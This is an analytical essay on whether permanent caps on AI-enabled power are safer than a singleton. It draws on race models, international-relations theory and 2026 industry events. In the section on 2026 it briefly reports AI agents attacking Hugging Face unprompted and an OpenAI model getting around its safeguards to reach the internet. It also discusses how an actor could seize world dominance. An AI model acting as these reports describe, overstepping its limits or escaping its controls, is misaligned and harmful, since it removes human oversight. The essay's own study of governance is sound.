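# Would permanent caps on power make the world less safe? Rivalry among capped powers and the case for a singleton

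## Power caps, singletons and the objection in outline

A permanent cap on power is a rule, meant never to lapse, that no single state, company, person or AI system may hold more than a fixed share of AI-enabled power. AI-enabled power is whatever advanced AI lets its holder do, such as run an economy with few workers or field an army with few soldiers. In a capped world, every actor stays under this limit, so several powers always exist side by side. The main objection to a cap is that these powers may race, fight and lose control of dangerous technologies, and a cap that never lapses would keep them exposed to these dangers for good. People who press this objection would rather have a single agency at the top that can coordinate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world order a singleton.

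### Who wants a cap, and what they have proposed

The wish for a cap comes from a fear that a ruler with enough artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all human work, would no longer need other people. Rulers have so far needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight, and those people could refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group could use a huge AI workforce to seize power over existing institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the same worry about companies, since a laboratory that built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to take over. The fear applies on a larger scale to states. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched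 a future in which American superintelligence leaves the United States with, for example, 99 per cent of world output.

The philosopher William MacAskill comes closest to calling for a cap. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he wrote that people should try to stop any single country from becoming hegemonic after AGI. He included democracies, since they could well turn autocratic once neither their economies nor their armies need human labour. He suggested a multilateral AGI project, or a bigger role in chipmaking for democracies other than the United States. He didn't specify a maximum percentage of power. He also argued for explicitly temporary commitments, with major new laws and institutions expiring after, say, 20 years unless renewed, and quoted Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. So MacAskill shares the aim of a permanent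 cap but would probably object to making it permanent.

The numbers he does give are high and provisional. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The treaty would be interim, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

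Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives a lower figure. In its model, companies with shareholders all over the world develop AGI. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, and Bostrom suggests in a parenthesis that there might be a limit, "such as 20% for any single country". This would limit foreign holdings in one firm, and the government of the firm's home country could still regulate the firm or even halt its work.

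*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed list of mechanisms. It discusses a proposed security processor for AI chips that could prove to outsiders what a chip is doing or stop it from doing certain things. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, with or without such devices, states could prevent any one state from getting too far ahead by capping the inputs to AI training, the total computing power in their data centres or the measured abilities of their AI systems, or by giving each bloc a veto over the others' projects. They call these ideas radical and speculative, and they do not specify a maximum share of power. They also aim to uphold the current balance of power, which is very lopsided, so their goal differs from holding everyone under one common ceiling.

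Keep the Future Human, a proposal for hard limits on computation, is even further from a permanent cap on a share of power. Under the proposal, chips could connect only to an approved list of other chips, which caps the size of any cluster. Because that limit is absolute rather than relative, an actor with many clusters could still own most of the world's computing power. None of these proposals, then, is such a cap. A permanent cap is best understood as the extreme version of a family of ideas, and it is worth studying because the objection is strongest when the cap never ends.

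### What a share limit implies

Suppose *n* actors hold all the power and none holds more than a share *s*. Their shares add up to 1, so *n* × *s* must be at least 1, and *n* must be at least 1/*s*. A cap of 20 per cent therefore guarantees at least five actors. A cap of 30 per cent guarantees at least four, since 1/*s* is about 3.33 and must be rounded up, and a cap of 50 per cent guarantees at least two.

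These are only minimums, because a cap limits how large a share of power can be but not how small. Under a 30 per cent cap, three powers could hold 30 per cent each, and the remaining 10 per cent could belong to a fourth power or be split among a thousand small groups with a hundredth of a per cent each. The world with a thousand small groups would be much more dangerous if a hundredth of a per cent were enough to make a pandemic.

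A share is also relative, which has some odd effects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) put the American share of global AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Computing power is only one ingredient of power, but it is measurable, so it can serve here as a stand-in, with the remaining 5 per cent assigned to one further actor. How would this world get under a 30 per cent cap?

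One way to meet a 30 per cent cap is for everyone else to grow. If the United States stayed at 75 units, the world total would have to rise from 100 to 250 units, and the other three actors would together need seven times what they have now. The other way is to cut. If the United States alone cut back, to about 10.7 units, it would hold 30 per cent of the new total, but China's unchanged 15 units would be 42 per cent, putting China in breach even though it had built no new chips. Cuts alone would meet the cap only if the United States and China both came down to 7.5 units, out of a world total of 25. A 30 per cent cap would therefore require large changes to the current distribution, and a 20 per cent cap would require larger ones.

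A workable cap would need a rule for deciding who counts as one actor. Two allies with 30 per cent each, under a joint command, are in most respects a single power with 60.

The objection is to a cap that works. A cap that governments could secretly evade would be a bad idea for reasons unrelated to singletons. We therefore assume that inspectors can measure and verify everyone's share of power and that everyone obeys the cap, except where an argument depends on whether these conditions hold.

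### One power, two powers, many powers

Scholars of international relations classify worlds by the number of leading powers. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world has two (as in the Cold War), and a multipolar world has several. Writers on AI use "multipolar" more loosely. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, applies the term to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would include a planet divided between two superpowers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats unipolar and multipolar as the ends of a spectrum. At the unipolar end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order through strict surveillance, while at the multipolar end, a great variety of people, AI agents and institutions cooperate through shared rules.

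The stricter usage is better here because two rivals may behave quite differently from five. A cap does not determine whether the world is bipolar or multipolar. A ceiling of 30 per cent prevents two powers from owning everything, but it still allows two powers to have 30 per cent each while forty minor states have 1 per cent each. Most observers would call that world bipolar.

### What a singleton is

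A singleton, as Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among its powers would be the following two:

- It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
- It can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

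The first of these separates a singleton from ordinary unipolarity. The United States was the sole superpower of the 1990s, but it could not have taken away the Russian missiles that could destroy it. A world government on Earth would also fail Bostrom's test if independent space colonies lay within reach.

The concept is otherwise very broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. Bostrom also counts cases with no government at all. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures together would be an "agency" in his broad sense. Or a moral code might spread whose followers are required to favour other followers. Once enough agents had adopted it and could monitor and enforce compliance, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join. If the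 code was also prescriptive enough to coordinate world society, the result would be a singleton. A singleton could contain a huge variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does today. It could even confine itself to background conditions such as security and be almost invisible in daily life. A limited singleton is one whose powers cover only a few matters, such as weapons and the prevention of conquest.

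On Bostrom's account, all of these can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. He adds that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". Because the concept is so broad, an argument that relies on it can go wrong by mixing different kinds of singleton. It is fairly easy to imagine how a dictatorship might come about, and fairly easy to defend a democratic world republic. But using the first to show that a singleton is achievable and the second to show that it is safe does not establish that either is both achievable and safe.

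Advanced AI matters to this debate because it might give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A cap on power is meant, roughly, to prevent this. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the period, since one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that such a lead after AGI might look like a project that automates more than 99 per cent of the economy, rapidly builds its own army, disarms every other military power without bloodshed and stops anyone else from developing superintelligence. The note admits that this is speculative.

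The remaining term is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds the word awkward because it suggests that nobody is able to leave, whereas in some of the most important cases the people in charge could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. Permanent caps and singletons are both candidates for lock-in. MacAskill describes how two countries might make a treaty bind indefinitely by building all their military and law-enforcement AI to uphold it and inspecting each other's systems to check. If that is possible, a cap that is meant never to lapse could actually last.

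### The objection, premise by premise

MacAskill has put the case against his own side fairly. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, that many people who worry about existential risk favour quite intense concentration of power, and that this is "not an insane view". If any of many actors could build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible bioweapon, it is natural to want very few actors, perhaps only one, until the danger has passed. This reasoning concerns a dangerous period. Turned against a permanent cap, it becomes more ambitious:

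1. A permanent cap keeps several powers in being for as long as it lasts.
2. Several powers will race one another, fight, let dangerous technologies spread, and compete away much of what people care about.
3. A singleton would not do these things, or would do far less of them.
4. The dangers that a singleton brings with it are smaller than the dangers it removes.
5. So a permanent cap is a mistake.

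Each premise can fail separately. The arithmetic guarantees that a capped world contains several actors, but not that they are rivals. Five provinces of a peaceful federation might each hold 20 per cent of the power, and whatever enforces the cap may itself be a kind of singleton. The premise about rivalry combines four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others: states that never fight may still race, and states that do neither may still be unable to keep a pathogen out of the wrong hands. The singleton's good behaviour does not follow from Bostrom's definition, which gives it the ability to prevent an arms race but does not require it to use that ability well. The premise MacAskill rejects is the comparison of dangers. He thinks that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that the kind of person who reaches the top is likely to be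 worse than average.

The objection's premises also fall short of its conclusion, because abolishing a cap permits a singleton but does not guarantee one. The rivals might instead enter a long struggle for first place that nobody wins. Let *C* be the chance of an irreversible catastrophe in a capped world, *S* the chance under a singleton (including the danger of setting it up), and *R* the chance in a world with no cap where the rivals carry on. If *q* is the probability that a singleton forms once the cap is gone, the risk without a cap is *qS* + (1 − *q*)*R*. The objection succeeds only if this is less than *C*.

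The objection depends a good deal on how a cap affects rivalry. Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 20 per cent and *S* is 10, so that every premise about the singleton is true. If rivalry is no worse without a cap than with one, *R* is also 20, and even a small chance of a singleton means that the cap raises the overall risk. But if the cap was restraining a scramble for supremacy, and *R* is 40, the objection succeeds only when *q* is above two-thirds.

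## Racing: does a ceiling stop it or redirect it?

Competitors sometimes skip precautions because they fear that being careful would make them lose the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a small mathematical model to describe this problem among teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model shows how sensible people can end up taking risks that none of them wants, and it can be adapted to study what a ceiling on power would change.

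### Why rivals cut safety

The model's main quantities are these:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill *c* minus its level of precaution *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Skimping on safety gains a team little when µ is large, because skill mostly decides the race, but can put it well ahead when µ is small.

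Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that drops to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point less likely to be safe, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same. They stop only at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20 per cent to 50.

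This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In general, the equilibrium safety level here is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is above 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the game for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. A front-runner with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 can therefore afford a safety level of only 0.3. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

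| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

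This model is very simple, with one finishing line and teams that choose their safety levels only once. But it supports the objection's claim that rivals race and, for most settings, the further claim that a world with more rivals is worse.

### What a ceiling does to the prize

A cap affects the model by changing enmity, *e*, which measures how much better it is to win than to watch a rival win. Some of that difference is power. Losing might be nearly as bad as a disaster if the winner could take over the world. Under a cap, the loser keeps its independence and much of its wealth, so *e* should fall. Some enmity would remain, since people can hate a rival's ideology however much power the rival has.

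A 20 per cent cap also guarantees that the number of teams, *n*, is at least five. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the risk depends on *n* multiplied by the enmity between teams, *e*. Five teams are then as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1 only if the cap lowers enmity from 1 to 0.4.

A ceiling can also make racing more dangerous. It holds the leading actors roughly level, and the inspectors who verify everyone's share of power reveal a good deal about everyone's capability. In the version of the model where everyone knows everything, the winner's safety comes entirely from its lead, so two equal front-runners would take no precautions if there were anything left to win. The cap has to shrink the prize enough to make up for this.

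*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how a smaller prize could slow a race between three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but haste raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power this way and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it himself. When he halves the prize from 50 to 25 per cent of the industry's value, the companies cut this research to about 8 per cent of their computing power and the risk falls to 49 per cent.

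If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk would be 12 per cent, still double the 6 per cent that the companies would reach under a common rule on research. The difference arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own haste creates, and a ceiling does not change that. The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If Gan sets the risk at full speed at 25 per cent, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 per cent in his main case.

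*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study a promise by AI firms to share out extreme profits, which would shrink the prize for winning a race. A permanent cap on power would shrink the prize in a similar way. If the cap works as intended, it removes the strongest reason to race, which is the hope of ruling everyone else or the fear of being ruled.

### Where racing survives

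An actor with 25 per cent of the world's power could gain up to 75 points without a cap, but only 5 under a 30 per cent ceiling. For an actor with 2 per cent, the possible gain falls from 98 points to 28, which would still multiply its power by fifteen. So a ceiling most reduces the incentive to race for actors near it, while those well below it can go on racing one another. Those further behind may also be more inclined to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race where they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. Restraining the leader doesn't necessarily stop the others from racing either. In Gan's model, when one company slows almost to a standstill, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 per cent of computing power to 35, and the risk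 falls only to 57 per cent.

Racing can also move to qualities that inspectors do not count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of ballistic-missile launchers but did not limit the warheads each missile could carry, and over the following years both put several warheads on many of their missiles. A cap on computing power would leave room for a race in algorithms, and a cap on Earthly resources would leave room for one in space. Even honest and well-funded inspectors would have to decide what to count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, point out that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often do exactly the same things, so inspectors would need to see into a state's economic and military secrets. Assuming that a cap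 is measured and verified therefore rules out this kind of racing only if inspectors measure everything that gives power, because racing would otherwise move to whatever their list omits, however accurately they measure what is on it.

The remaining case is a sudden breakout, in which an actor gets so far ahead that nobody can enforce the cap on it. Here we no longer assume that everyone obeys, because an actor could be tempted to cheat. The actor with 25 per cent can gain 5 points by following the rules. A secret project with a one-in-ten chance of total control would gain it 7.5 points on average, if failure carried no penalty. Heavy penalties would make the project less attractive, but they wouldn't deter someone who expected to be beyond punishment. Fear of a breakout would also give the others a reason to prepare one of their own, or to attack first. A cap would stop most racing for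 supremacy if it made breakout practically impossible, but actors might continue the race in secret if breakout were only forbidden.

### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies compete with no ceiling on what the winner can gain. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, rewrote its policy on when to halt work on a dangerous model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the Armstrong model's result for well-informed teams, in which a front-runner is only as cautious as its lead allows.

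By September Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators and left the limits on pace to be agreed with others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to take in evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies might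 instead hold back what they had made. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest laboratories within nine hours.

Governments were less keen. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and a complaint in China's *Global Times* that the plan was meant to hold China back. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and lets each company choose its own speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

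OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed down somewhat. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next model until at least January. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

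UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), published on 3 December, put Anthropic's delay at six weeks or more and said that smaller research projects were continuing. Amodei still wanted legislation because he thought only a law could make everyone comply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI worried that without shared rules, cautious companies would lose to reckless ones. The Chinese edition of the UA.News report adds that a private agreement to slow down might be illegal collusion between competitors, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

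These events are fairly good evidence about racing without a cap. The heads of rival companies said publicly that they were going too fast and asked for rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves, which is what the models predict of people caught in a race. Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can slow down a little by itself, though Anthropic was near the front and delayed only one stage of training, by six weeks. Its motives are hard to separate, because it had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier and had reason to look responsible.

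None of this tests a cap, because nobody limited what the winner could gain. We can't tell from the companies' behaviour how much they would slow down if the prize were smaller. They also had a government above them that could impose a common speed limit, while the great powers of a capped world would have nothing above them except whatever enforced the cap. And companies mostly compete for customers, whereas states also compete because they fear each other, and that fear may persist when there is little left to win.

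### Removing the rivals altogether

An advocate of a singleton would reply that a ceiling only makes the prize smaller, and that racing stops for good only when no rivals remain. The Armstrong model supports this, because a lone team cannot lose and so has no reason to choose anything but total safety. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

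But a binding common rule can also prevent racing, even among rivals. In Gan's model, three companies under such a rule choose the same pace as a single company would, because the rule makes all of them slow down together and nobody gains a lead. The advocate of a singleton can answer that someone has to enforce such a rule on states, and that an enforcer nobody can resist is already a limited singleton. On that view, the disagreement is over how much power the enforcer needs.

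A more serious problem for the advocate is that the race to become the singleton may be the most dangerous race of all. The winner would take everything and might keep it for good, so enmity would be close to 1. It could even exceed 1, meaning that teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, a possibility that Armstrong and his co-authors mention but do not model. When Gan raises the prize to 75 per cent of the industry's value, the companies in his model put everything into capability research except the 5 per cent reserved for safety, and the risk rises to 81 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how such a race might go between the United States and China. Both would have less time to make AI safe and more reason for secrecy. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse, and those willing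 to abandon safety might get there first.

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the risky period is the long, uncertain approach to AGI, when states misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. This would help the case for a singleton only if the race for supremacy were open, but the prize gives every competitor a reason to hide what it is doing. Its advocates have a better answer, which is that the race for a singleton happens once, while capped rivals may race again whenever a new technology appears.

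Even so, advocates of a singleton have to account for the danger of the race. Suppose Gan's figures applied to states, with a 49 per cent risk of catastrophe for rivals under a cap and 75 per cent for rivals without one. An uncapped race that produced a singleton would have exposed the world to the 75 per cent risk before the singleton could prevent anything. Even if the singleton then kept the peace perfectly, abolishing the cap would have been a mistake unless the capped world's total risk, including later races and other dangers, came to more than 75 per cent. The case for a singleton is much stronger if one can form without a race.

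## War between capped powers

States can go to war without racing each other first, and some capped powers would probably be strong enough to do the others terrible harm. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers make war least likely, and their answers range from one to many.

### How many great powers make for peace?

Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued that a system of many powers is more stable than a system of two. Five powers form ten pairs and two form only one, so in a world of five, a state that quarrels with a neighbour over one matter may well need its help with another. Each state also has to divide its attention among four rivals, which makes it harder to focus heavily on one of them or keep up an arms race. But Deutsch and Singer define a stable system as one in which most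 members survive, large wars don't happen, and no single nation becomes dominant. A singleton wouldn't meet that definition even if nobody ever fought, so their argument doesn't directly compare a capped world with a singleton.

Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that a world with two powers was safer than one with several. Each superpower in a bipolar world knows who its main enemy is and relies mostly on its own strength. With several powers, a state may attack because it wrongly expects others to stay out, or an ally it needs may drag it into a war. Waltz also used the word "stability", at first to mean that a system lasts and adjusts peacefully. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro points out that Waltz later dropped peace from the definition and kept only durability.

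William Wohlforth made the case for a single great power in 1999. He argued that the United States had become too strong for any other state to hope to beat in a war or a long rivalry, which ended the contest for world leadership that had caused earlier wars. In his view, it also had the means and motive to calm local conflicts, and weaker states did better by siding with it than by arming against it.

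Monteiro accepts that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one of them, but he argues that other wars remain likely. The great power will end up fighting weaker states that resist if it tries to preserve or improve its position, and weaker states will fight among themselves if it withdraws from the world. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended in 1989 (59 per cent), compared with about 33 of the previous 213 years (about 15 per cent).

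Monteiro's argument is less damaging to the case for a singleton than it seems. His theory applies only while other states keep considerable freedom of action, and he says it would no longer hold if the strongest state controlled how all the others behaved abroad, as a singleton would. His count also treats a year of occupying Afghanistan like a year of the Second World War, although only a war between great powers is likely to threaten civilisation. The count rests on one country in one unipolar period, and he considers that period too short to test such theories.

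Studies of longer periods haven't settled the matter. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a statistical study of the major powers from 1820 to 1965. They measured how concentrated military, industrial and demographic strength was among these powers at five-year intervals, and compared that with how much war the powers fought. Greater concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Both findings are weak evidence, because the study covers only about 30 intervals and a few huge wars account for most of the fighting.

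This research is also hard to apply to a cap because a world can be bipolar in two ways. Two states can hold most of the power, or many states can line up in two hostile alliances, as Europe's great powers had done by 1914. A cap prevents extreme concentration of power in one state, but five equal powers can still form two blocs. The historical record gives no good reason to think that five capped powers would be either much safer or much more dangerous than two.

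### Why rivals fight at all

War destroys things that the winner would have liked to keep, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on a similar division beforehand. James Fearon asked in 1995 why they sometimes fail to agree, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed his answer.

Suppose two powers are dividing a territory worth 1. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.6 and the weaker with probability 0.4, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the stronger power and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the weaker. Any agreement that gives the stronger power between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than fighting. So if they fight, something must have stopped them from making or trusting such an agreement.

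One possible obstacle is private information. If the weaker power doesn't know how good its rival's army is, it has to guess how much to offer. A generous offer is likely to keep the peace but may give away more than necessary, while a low one risks war. A verified cap should help, since inspectors would tell each power how strong the others are. But they could not tell anyone how much a rival is willing to suffer for what it wants, or how well untested weapons would work.

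Powell doubts that private information can explain every war. After several years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength quite well, yet some wars continue. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims, because it learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

Fearon considered a different obstacle, which is that some things, such as a holy city, can't be divided. Powell replies that the two sides could still draw lots for the city, with the same odds as in a war but without the destruction. But the loser of the draw could refuse to hand the city over. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

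### What a ceiling does to preventive war

The best-known commitment problem arises when one power is rising and its rival is declining. The rising power would like to promise its rival good treatment in future, but both know that it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. The declining power may therefore start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

Powell gives a general condition for this. Write *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) for what the rising and declining powers could each secure by fighting at time *t*, *B* for the total value of everything there is to divide, now and in future, and δ for how much a power values the next period relative to this one. Bargaining must break down if

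δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side is how much the rising power's position improves from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus the two powers would share by not fighting. War follows when the improvement is bigger than the surplus, because the rising power then can't credibly promise enough to make its rival wait.

The condition becomes simpler if both powers are very patient and the shift happens all at once. Let *d* be the fraction of value that war destroys and Δ the increase in the rising power's chance of winning. The declining power attacks if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, or equivalently Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*). When war destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

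Suppose the stronger power in the example holds 30 per cent of the world's power and the weaker holds 20. If each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength, the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, as above. Without a cap, the weaker power's chance of winning may approach 1 as it grows, so Δ is 0.6 and the stronger power attacks. Under a 30 per cent cap, the weaker power can only draw level, which raises its chance from 0.4 to 0.5, so Δ is 0.1 and there is no reason for war.

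The stronger power attacks if fighting now would give it more each year than the most it can expect each year after its rival has risen. In the table, we assume that the stronger power keeps its own 30 per cent throughout.

| Value destroyed by war | War now | Waiting, no cap | Waiting, 50% cap | Waiting, 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
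| 5% | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Without a cap, the stronger power attacks in every row. A 50 per cent cap prevents war only if fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, and a 30 per cent cap still works when it would destroy a tenth. If war destroyed only a twentieth, neither cap would be enough. AI might reduce the attacker's losses in some wars, for instance by letting machines do the fighting or by disabling an enemy's weapons before it can use them. As those losses fall, a smaller shift in power can cause a war.

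Slow shifts in power are less dangerous than fast ones. Suppose the rival's rise takes so long that the stronger power gives equal weight to the years before and after it. If the rival conceded everything in the meantime, waiting would be worth up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the stronger power even without a cap, which is better than fighting for 0.48. But advanced AI might shift power very quickly, and a cap would be most useful then.

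States must also expect the cap to last if it is to remove the motive for preventive war. A declining power that expects the cap to lapse in 20 years will expect its rival's rise to resume then, so the motive would return as the date approached. This is a point in favour of a permanent cap over the expiring commitments that MacAskill prefers, at least if nobody can be confident of renewing them.

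However, permanent caps might worsen another cause of war. Powell notes that arming to deter an attack costs money every year, whereas a successful war might remove the need for it. If the powers are patient, at least one prefers war when fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on defence, and an advantage in attacking makes war more attractive still. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources and each side spent 12 per cent of those resources on deterrence, they would have reason to fight even though their relative power never changed.

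In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. The Soviet Union lasted another 38 years without that war, so it isn't inevitable. But a cap on each power's share doesn't limit the powers' total military spending. They could all double their armies and still obey the cap, and the spending would continue indefinitely. A permanent cap would therefore be safer if it came with an agreement to keep overall armaments low.

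### When rivals doubt the ceiling

So far we have assumed that everyone obeys the cap and that everyone knows this. Our argument depends heavily on the second assumption. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes an argument by Alexandre Debs and Monteiro about states that build up their forces. A new weapons programme can take years to produce anything usable. If rivals can see it from the start, they can attack before it is ready, and a state that knows this won't start one. The danger comes from build-ups that rivals can't see or aren't sure about.

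A little doubt can lead the stronger power to attack a rival that may be innocent. Under the 30 per cent cap, if war destroys a fifth of the value, waiting is worth 0.60 if the rival obeys, but only 0.20 if it is secretly preparing to break out and dominate. The stronger power attacks if waiting is worth less than 0.48 on average, which happens once it puts the chance of a breakout above 30 per cent. If war destroys only a tenth of the value, a chance of little more than 2 per cent is enough.

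Suspicion can lead to war even when it is mistaken. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. A power near the cap would be an obvious target, since it would need the least hidden strength to exceed it. It would also struggle to prove its innocence, because no inspection can prove that nothing is hidden. If it did have a secret project, the project's discovery could be as dangerous as its success. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay about how nations may compete over superintelligence, predicts that if nuclear powers catch one of their number running a secret project, they will respond with rapidly escalating threats, sabotage or pre-emptive attacks.

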